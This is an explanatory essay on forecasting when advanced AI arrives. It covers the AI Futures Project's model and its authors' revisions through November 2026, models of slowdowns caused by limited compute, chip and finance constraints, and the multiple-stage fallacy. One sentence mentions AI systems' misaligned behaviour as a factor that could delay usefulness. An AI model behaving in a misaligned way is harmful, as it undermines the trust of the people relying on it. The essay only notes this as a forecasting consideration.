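The new AI Futures Model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming. In the second, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The third stage begins with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers in research taste and can improve itself without them.

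The model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032. His main reasons were unknown limitations and mistakes, along with a possible shortage of training data. The model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, but he suspected data might lag.

Lifland wanted to allow less for unknown mistakes than he had in April, because the new model was better tested. The total shift was still about a year and a half, but it fell from roughly two-fifths of the remaining wait to one-third.

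He changed the late tail much more, moving his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. This lengthens a 36-year wait by 23 years, or almost two-thirds. A larger change at the far end makes sense because the model's errors have longer to build up. Because the team uses the Lindy effect as a rule of thumb, its members wouldn't confidently extend the time-horizon trend for thirty years, yet their simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

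For TED-AI, Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction, to a median of January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's output. The model left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could speed up the later stages. He still expected unknown mistakes to slow this period down, but he thought these known omissions mattered more. His adjustments shrank the gap between the medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI from about five and a half years to two and a half.

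Kokotajlo was unsure which way to adjust. He felt the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, given how much AI had improved in the previous five. But he also took seriously the possibility that current systems learn too inefficiently from data, or cannot keep learning after deployment.

He was also suspicious of the recent speed-up in AI progress. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and they couldn't keep expanding it so quickly once it took up most of their training budgets. He therefore thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He widened both tails of the model's forecasts and added a year to their medians, which moved the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030 and the Superhuman AI Researcher from 2030 to 2031.

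### Modes, medians and newspaper reports

Much of the press coverage of the new model in January 2026 presented it as a long postponement. For example, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a *Guardian* article, contrasts the old date of 2027 with new dates of the early 2030s for autonomous programming and 2034 for superintelligence.

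The AI Futures Project complained about people confusing an old modal estimate with the result of a run on median parameters. The run used Lifland's parameters, but *The Guardian* and several other newspapers attributed its result to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years.

A run with median parameters can give a quite different date from the median of all the runs. Suppose a milestone requires two independent advances, each with an even chance of happening by 2030. A run that uses both median dates puts the milestone in 2030. But the chance that both advances have happened by then is only 25%, so the median of all the runs is later.

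A detailed scenario can mislead in a similar way. In a discussion titled *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025*, one of the scenario's authors says that the scenario was faster than the team's medians but close to most of their modes, around 2027 or 2028. A reader replies that Kokotajlo has described building the scenario by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next, and that this method makes the total timeline too short.

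Suppose a scenario has five independent steps. Each most often takes six months but averages a year, because some steps take much longer. Adding up the most likely durations gives two and a half years. If the durations follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for skewed waiting times, the most likely total is four and a half years. Part of the gap between a scenario's date and a later median forecast can therefore come from adding up the most likely durations, without any new evidence about AI.

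### Earlier dates in 2026

The slowdown that Kokotajlo expected had not appeared by April 2026. The AI Futures Project's model had assumed that time horizon was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now shortened this to four months, and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In one quarter, ordinary evidence had roughly offset the delay that Lifland had added to his forecast outside the model.

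In August the team added two ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so the simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

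months to arrival = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the simple method gives May 2028. If present uplift were only 1.2, near the top of the range in one METR study, the same calculation would give about May 2029.

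The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats as encouraging. However, the same people chose the numbers for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen ones that confirmed their existing views. The methods also rely on the same projections of computing power, so they could all be wrong together if, for example, companies built data centres faster than expected.

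The three authors' own forecasts for the Automated Coder were much less alike, especially in the late tail.

| August 2026 forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three authors' medians span about two years, but their 90th percentiles span forty. They all used the same model and had access to much the same evidence, so the disagreement in the tail comes from their inputs and the adjustments they made afterwards. Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier and became slightly more confident in it. Lifland again moved his later, mainly because of unknown mistakes and data.

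Lifland's 80% interval had also narrowed since December, from about 58 years to 43. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog had asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty. The reply was that it should on average, but that uncertainty could grow if timelines lengthened, because the probability would spread over more years in the late tail. Lifland's timelines and late tail had both shortened.

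### What Halstead's cut implies

Halstead first published his own parameters in August 2026. They implied a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the probabilities to 60% and 80%.

The formula that Ord and colleagues use for flawed models offers one way to interpret the cut. Suppose Halstead saw a 20% chance that the model was wrong. His fallback probability for 2030, x, then has to satisfy:

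0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × x = 60%

The solution is x = 20%. The same calculation for 2035, taking "nearly 90%" as 90%, gives 40%. Both are well above Davidson's 8% for AGI by 2036, although an Automated Coder is an easier milestone to reach. Other combinations fit the cut equally well.

| Chance that the model is wrong | Fallback probability by January 2030 | Fallback probability by January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
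| 15% | 3% | 23% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 37% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

The less a forecaster doubts the model, the later their fallback forecast must be to justify a ten-point cut. On this reading, the chance that the model is wrong can't be much below 14%, because below that even a fallback probability of zero for 2030 would not lower the total enough.

Halstead did not give such a breakdown and may not have had a mixture in mind. An unlisted obstacle could instead delay arrival in every case. If the model's probability rises steadily between the dates he gives, a delay of about six months would lower the 2030 figure from 70% to 60%, but lowering the 2035 figure from 90% to 80% would take about two and a half years. A single fixed delay therefore doesn't fit both corrections, but obstacles that delay slower paths more could.

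Halstead also gave specific reasons to expect earlier dates. Early results from one research group suggested that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, already matched experts at research taste on certain tasks, and he expected more investment than the forecasting model assumed. His reason to expect later dates was that AI systems' poor judgment or misaligned behaviour might limit their usefulness, even if their technical skill keeps improving. The ten-point cut was his net adjustment for all of this, so his allowance for unknown unknowns alone may have been larger.

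On any of these readings, ten percentage points of probability move from before 2030 to after 2035, which doubles the probability of the later period from about 10% to 20%. Halstead's 90th percentile is January 2050, so half of that 20% falls after that date.

Halstead adjusted the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI directly in the simulations. He capped it at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. In a quarter of the runs he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for unknown steps that AI researchers must complete one after another. Unlike a single shift of the median, this method trims both very slow and very fast transitions.

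### Forecasting only the fastest feasible case

In August 2026, the team decided to forecast only the fastest technically feasible progress, leaving out the chance that a government or the companies would slow it down. They thought this would be more informative than trying to estimate that chance.

Suppose a reader accepts a forecast that gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if development continues at full speed, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. The overall probability is then 35%. The 30% must be the chance of a slowdown in cases where TED-AI would otherwise have arrived before 2028. A slowdown may be more likely in those cases than on average, since rapid progress could persuade governments to act.

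The decision to leave out political delays makes comparisons with earlier forecasts less exact, because an author who used to allow for those delays would get an earlier median from that change alone. It also makes the forecasts harder to grade. If a government restricts large training runs in 2027 and TED-AI doesn't arrive, nobody will be able to tell from that whether the technical forecast was right.

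### The update of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported a much larger change than in August. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, he said in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted on the blog thezvi.

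The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, from which the team calculated that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up at least this large by November had been under 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the model and even lower in the other authors' versions.

The team first tried several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. It then returned to the full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had produced the 1.7-fold speed-up by November, which gave a median of February 2027. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later, because a speed-up already under way in May had grown more slowly since then.

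This filtering treats a rough estimate as exact. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. A forecaster who had thought a large speed-up very unlikely has some reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model.

Suppose the forecaster gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. Under Bayes's rule, the report raises the probability to 25%. If the forecaster had also allowed a 20% chance that the model was wrong, and would have given the speed-up a 30% chance in that case, the overall probability would start at about 9% and rise to 45%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how doubt about a model can be useful for a reason unrelated to delay, because it lets a forecaster respond faster when progress is surprisingly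 quick.

Others thought the team had moved too far. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from AI that can do AI research to AI that can do everything. Many people with long timelines expect that step to be slow, because AI would need data from fields where data are hard to collect. Evidence about the speed of research inside Anthropic doesn't show how long collecting those data would take.

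Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains much of the acceleration. If so, the acceleration depends on a continually growing supply of chips, and AI's own contribution is smaller than the team assumed. He had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind, so his disagreement is mainly about what they imply.

### Whether the adjustments helped

At the end of 2025, Lifland's decision to add time looked sound. The faults in the old model had all made its dates too early, and he wrote that his own median of 2030 now seemed more accurate than the model's December 2028. Progress in 2025 also supported the decision. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures had been only about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

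By November 2026 the same adjustment looked less helpful. A Superhuman AI Researcher can automate all of AI research, including the programming, so if one arrives in 2027, the old model's date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder will probably have been too late, and Lifland's date of 2030 will have been further off.

The old model would then have come closer than the improved one, partly by luck. About two years of the five-year correction came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before programming was fully automated. The November evidence suggests that AI was by then speeding up research much more than the new model implied. The old model was wrong to leave out diminishing returns, but the team may have lowered the speed-up from intermediate systems too much. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the new model's error and reached no firm conclusion.

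The surprises have also been much larger than the authors' allowances for them, which moved their medians for automated programming by a year or two at most. Repairs to the 2025 model moved its date five years later, and the evidence of autumn 2026 moved Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher about three years earlier. Shifting the whole forecast later would have helped with the first change but hurt with the second. Widening both tails, as Kokotajlo did in December 2025, would have left more room for either. But in August 2026 he narrowed his forecast slightly because his three methods agreed.

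## Models of a slowdown caused by limited compute

A shortage of computing power, or compute, is easier to quantify than most obstacles to AI progress. Companies order chips and start building data centres years before they can use them, so forecasters can use these plans to estimate when compute growth will slow. They can then use the long record of how AI improved as compute grew to estimate how long the slowdown would delay a milestone.

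Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) conclude in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that if a company's compute doubles half as often as before, the time horizon of its AI systems will also double half as often.

### From compute to time horizon

The argument starts from two trends between 2019 and 2025. METR's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months. The compute that OpenAI used for training and experiments also grew exponentially, at a roughly constant rate. The first assumption is that time horizon depends only on effective compute:

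Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. F can be almost any smooth function at this stage. In terms of growth rates, the equation becomes:

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

The number s is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second assumption concerns where better algorithms come from. In the model, researchers find them by running experiments, so progress depends on the compute available for experiments, E:

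dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio can only settle down when its top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If algorithms improved faster than this for a while, the difficulty of finding new ideas would grow faster than the supply of experiments, and progress would slow back to this rate. While compute grows as fast as it has been, half of any gap between the actual rate of progress and this rate closes within months.

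Finally, the model assumes that companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. C and E then both grow at the same rate as total research compute, g, so that:

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates for six years, so s must have been constant too. Halving g therefore halves the growth rate of time horizon. A forecaster can find the whole factor that multiplies g by dividing the past growth rate of time horizon by that of compute, without knowing s or λ/β separately.

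Better algorithms contributed almost as much as compute to past growth in time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms made training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. In their model, halving compute growth still halves the growth of time horizon, because a company with less compute runs fewer experiments and so improves its algorithms more slowly. They also try a version in which algorithmic progress depends on the number of human researchers. In that version, if staff numbers keep growing at their usual rate, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

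### The test and the projections

To test whether s is constant, the researchers needed AI models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so they used two openly available language model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If the theory is right, a log-log graph of time horizon against compute should show parallel straight lines.

The lines were close to straight. After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation across 30 data points (R² = 0.906). The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the larger versions had less data relative to their size. The ratio of data to model size probably stayed closer to constant in the models behind METR's trend. Adjusting for this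 raised R² to 0.949.

This evidence is limited, as they acknowledge. It covers only two families, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. A curve that bends downwards as compute grows fits slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. In their projection, the compute slowdown delays when AI can do week-long tasks by two years with the straight line and by seven with the curve.

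The main projections use the straight line and OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI is then projected to reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches them seven years later than it would if the trend continued. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

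An example with later figures gives a sense of scale. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* counts a work-month as 167 hours. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts the best time horizons of September 2026 at over 16 hours with 50% reliability and about three hours with 80%, in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by Benjamin Todd. The time needed to reach a work-month from there is:

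| Reliability | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At four months per doubling | If compute growth halves immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 27 months |
| 80% | 3 hours | 5.8 | 23 months | 46 months |

The faster path in the first row, counted from September 2026, reaches a work-month in late 2027, so a slowdown that begins in 2028 would come too late to delay it. The four-year delay in the original projection depended on the older seven-month doubling time, which put the milestone after the start of the slowdown.

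A slowdown in compute growth could still delay more demanding milestones. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI would need about three and a half years to get from one-month tasks to hundred-year tasks, and nearly seven if compute growth halved.

The change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time is also hard to explain with the model. If time horizon grows in proportion to compute, a company whose compute had been quadrupling each year would have needed to increase it elevenfold a year to produce that change. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

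The rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which had made Kokotajlo suspicious of the speed-up, may explain the difference. According to Todd, reinforcement learning went from a tiny share of training compute in 2024 to most of it, so its compute can now grow only as fast as the total. If this shift caused the faster doubling, growth in time horizon could slow again even while companies' compute keeps quadrupling.

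### Why compute might stop growing so fast

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because each expansion takes longer than the last. Investors don't know how much a larger system will earn, so they prefer to expand in stages and see the returns from each stage before paying for the next. How long they wait depends on what has to be built.

| What the company needs | Investment | Approximate wait |
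|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. The extra time accumulates because each stage begins only after the previous one has shown results. Three stages of two, three and four years take nine years in total, compared with six if each took two. Edelman and Ho estimate that the 2025 trend would have led to a trillion-dollar chip cluster around 2030, and that longer waits would delay it to about 2035.

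Edelman and Ho also give reasons why the effect could be smaller. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money to build, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a system's value before it goes on sale. The effect could also be larger, because Edelman and Ho did not include the time it takes to train enough workers for a large expansion in chip production, and they say they may have missed other bottlenecks.

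Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024), covers what was physically possible, leaving aside what investors would want. It examines electric power, chip production, data and a limit on training speed called the latency wall. This limit exists because some calculations have to wait for earlier ones to finish, and adding chips doesn't shorten that wait. Epoch AI found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. According to The Decoder, that is about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 used, and power and chip production are the biggest obstacles to reaching it.

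*Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), which Epoch published three months later, estimates that moving data between and within chips starts to limit training at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of the size of the training run that the August analysis considered feasible. The latency wall is at 2 × 10³¹ operations, a hundred times the size of that run. Processing much more data in each training step could raise these limits, so the hardware probably doesn't impose a hard ceiling before 2030.

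Chip factories look like a tighter constraint. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading AI chips, which Todd notes already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. AI companies have expanded by taking capacity that used to go to mobile phones, but they can double their share only once more. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Todd thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, compute would then grow by about 50% a year, compared with the three- to fivefold growth of recent years.

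Todd estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. The formula from Whitfill and colleagues gives a longer delay of roughly five to eight years, because less compute also slows algorithmic progress. Todd gets five to seven years when he assumes that growth in the research workforce slows too.

He also points out that AI companies could pay for faster expansion if their revenue reached trillions of dollars. TSMC, by comparison, has invested only $150 billion over the past five years. But Edelman and Ho estimate that a new factory takes four or five years, so one that opens in 2031 must be approved in 2026 or 2027, before AI companies have earned that revenue.

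### What companies bought in 2026

By late 2026, the leading AI companies showed no sign of the slowdown that Edelman and Ho had expected. Their argument used a growth rate of 2.2 times a year for OpenAI. According to the November entries in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

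Investors have also been less cautious than the argument assumes. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion. The company announced that expansion when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Much of the lending came before revenue rose sharply in 2026, so lenders were not waiting for each stage to pay off.

Part of the explanation is that suppliers guaranteed the loans. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion borrowed for chips, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors who lent without Broadcom's guarantee, and who also agreed to be repaid last, charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. The arrangement works as long as the suppliers can take on more risk. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the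 first limit on compute.

The wider industry has less room to increase its spending. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were investing nearly $700 billion in AI that year and still couldn't get enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that by the third quarter, total investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

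The world's supply of AI compute is already growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of it. Epoch AI found in October that the AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

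OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world supply grows by taking a larger share of it, and You's analysis shows how long that can last. Together they had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. To keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

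AI companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers. The model from Whitfill and colleagues counts only compute for training and experiments. If a company gives a growing share of its chips to paying customers, its research could slow down even while its total compute grows just as fast as before. The price of renting chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to You. More efficient hardware and software help to some extent. In one year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold.

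Electricity could also become a limit around the end of the decade. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 at current sales, so another tenfold expansion would need 40% or more. Because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, companies could pay two or three times the usual price, but new power plants would still take years to build.

Even if investment stopped growing, progress would slow gradually. Suppose a company's compute has been tripling every year, and its spending then stays flat while each dollar buys 30% more compute than the year before. If the old chips keep working, its compute still rises by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third. By the formula from Whitfill and colleagues, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about seven months, then nine, then eleven.

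### Why the hazard rate would fall

If AI arrives once developers have used enough compute, its hazard rate depends on how quickly they move through the range of amounts that might be enough. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Davidson on his takeoff model, made this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. By his count, the compute used for machine learning had grown by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since 1952, and almost half of those had come since 2010.

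Shulman thought it unlikely that building AGI would take only a tiny fraction of the compute in an insect's brain, or as much as rerunning evolution by brute force. He spread his probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. He estimated that the next ten years or so of growth in compute would cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude, so he gave roughly half of his probability to AGI arriving in that period, if it arrives at all. Davidson used similar reasoning when he counted increases in compute as trials.

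Suppose transformative AI needs up to ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every amount in that range equally likely. Todd estimates that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. The hazard rate is then 11% in the first year and rises to 16% by the fourth, because the amounts already reached have been ruled out. If compute growth then falls from fourfold a year to 50% a year, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, effective compute grows by only 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and the hazard rate drops to about 5%.

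| | Steady growth | Slowdown after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| Median | 4.5 years | 6 years |
| 90th percentile | 8 years | 19 years |

The slowdown adds a year and a half to the median and eleven years to the 90th percentile, but does not change the early tail. The wait depends on how close transformative AI was when the slowdown began. At the slower rate, it takes three more years if one order of magnitude is left and about seventeen if five are left.

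This helps explain why forecasters who agree about chips and power can assign very different probabilities to transformative AI arriving very late. *Slowdown After 2028* is pessimistic about both compute growth and how far AI still has to go. It projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so matching the expansion of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

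Todd expects the hazard rate to fall if by 2028–2032 nobody has built AI that can contribute to AI research, but his rough probabilities imply a mild decline. Leaving aside a major pause, he gives 40% to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If "the next few years" means up to the end of 2029, the average hazard rate is about 15% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. He warns that these probabilities can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, which is more than enough to remove the decline or make it much steeper.

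### If AI does the research

The slowdown model assumes that compute is the only input to better algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, so the model can't provide evidence against one. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until such a singularity begins, if it ever does.

Their alternative version, which adds human researchers as a second input, can be extended to show what the assumption leaves out. They cite estimates for OpenAI in which a 1% increase in research labour eventually improves algorithms by about 0.64%. If AI takes over all the research, and the number of AI researchers a company can run grows in proportion to its effective compute, a 1% improvement in algorithms provides 1% more researchers, who improve algorithms by a further 0.64%, and so on. Each round adds less than the last, so the total improvement levels off at about 2.8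 times the original.

If compute grew only 50% a year, algorithms would improve almost threefold a year with this feedback, compared with about 1.5-fold in the compute-only model. Today's rate is 3.5-fold, so automated research could make up for most of the lost algorithmic progress without causing a singularity. If the figure were above 1 instead of 0.64, each round of improvement would be larger than the last and progress would keep accelerating.

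The calculation includes growth in the number of AI researchers but leaves out growth in their skill, which would strengthen the feedback. It also assumes that extra researchers can always partly make up for missing experiments. If that is wrong, the feedback would be weaker. Measurements from 2026 suggest that AI was already speeding up research to some degree, so forecasters can't treat the compute-only result as a neutral starting point.

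### Abilities that more compute may not provide

Compute might also be the wrong quantity to base forecasts on. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that continual learning is "a huge bottleneck". Human employees become more useful over months as they learn from their mistakes and get to know the organisation, but current AI systems don't update themselves from experience in this way. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people.

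If fixing this takes a new idea, the hazard rate may depend little on the growth of compute. Todd observes that fundamental advances, such as deep learning itself or the transformer design behind today's language models, have occurred roughly once a decade. If the missing idea arrives at random at that average rate, the median wait is about seven years and the 90th percentile is 23. The late tail is then long even if chips and power remain plentiful. These estimates are rough because the rate comes from a handful of advances, made when far fewer people worked on AI.

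New ideas also depend partly on compute, because researchers need experiments to find and test them. Todd thinks that larger models that can process more information at once might provide enough of the benefits of continual learning. Smaller improvements, such as training models to reason, have appeared every one or two years, often just as the gains from an older method were running out.

Data may be a similar limit. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out around the time that compute growth slows. Reinforcement learning has largely removed this problem for mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. A company can have its model attempt 100,000 problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them.

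This works less well for running a project or choosing a business strategy, where it may take months to find out whether a decision was right. Todd considers this the strongest argument against very rapid progress. He gives the example of a software engineer who spends half the working week writing code and the rest deciding what to build and coordinating with other people. If AI makes the coding ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest, the engineer's output rises by only about 80%.

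AI is making some progress on these harder tasks. It can grade work that has no answer key, since judging a plan is often easier than writing one, and METR has found that AI improves at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks in its tests. However, AI started from a lower level on the messier tasks, so at the same rate of improvement it will take longer to reach a given level. A slowdown in compute growth around 2030 would therefore delay general-purpose AI much more than an Automated Coder.

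## Wars, regulation, pauses and other interruptions

A war, a financial crash or a ban on large training runs may come with little warning, unlike a chip shortage, so forecasters have to estimate how likely each one is and how long it would delay AI.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the fullest attempt to quantify such obstacles. The paper was written for an Open Philanthropy contest and uses the contest's definition of AGI, roughly AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is a harder milestone than TED-AI because it includes physical work.

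### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the path to AGI into ten steps. The probability of each step assumes that all the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
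| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

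Technical and industrial obstacles account for most of this result. The first five probabilities multiply to 1.1%, so the estimate would be close to 1% even without outside interruptions. The probability for running costs is low because they think computing has to become about 100,000 times more cost-efficient. On learning, they cite self-driving cars, which have to gather much of their experience on real roads, whereas an AI that plays Go can practise millions of games inside a computer.

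The last five probabilities multiply to 38%, which implies a 62% chance that at least one interruption pushes AGI past 2043. Even someone who gave the five technical steps an 80% chance of succeeding together would end up with a 30% chance of AGI by 2043 after accounting for these interruptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 41%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to survive six stages. An even chance at each stage gives 1.6%. Trump won, and in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that splitting almost any event into stages can make it look improbable.

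He blames several habits. People don't revise their view of the later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding. If Trump survived the first three stages, Silver's picture of Republican voters was probably wrong, so the remaining stages should have looked much easier. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they forget routes to the outcome that skip a stage.

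Forecasters who are reluctant to assign probabilities near 100% can badly underestimate an event that depends on many steps. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any step can't give a ten-step event more than an 11% chance. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that in late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Either number might have sounded overconfident without a market to support it.

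Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their probability for each step already assumes the earlier steps succeeded, and that they would give some later steps much lower chances otherwise. Their figures range from 16% to 95%, so they don't claim to be sure about any one step. In their view, people who expect AGI soon are the overconfident ones, because they have to believe that nearly everything will go right.

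Jeff Kaufman also defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, saying that it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy. Businesses use the same method to estimate how many potential customers will buy, and he finds that it works fairly well. However, a business can count how many people pass each stage, and nobody has such counts for AGI.

The multiplication itself is sound, so the dispute is about the ten numbers. Modest changes to all of them have a large combined effect.

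| Change to the ten probabilities | Chance of AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Raise each by ten percentage points, to at most 100% | 2.3% |
| Halve each step's chance of failure | 12% |
| Cut each step's chance of failure to a quarter | 38% |

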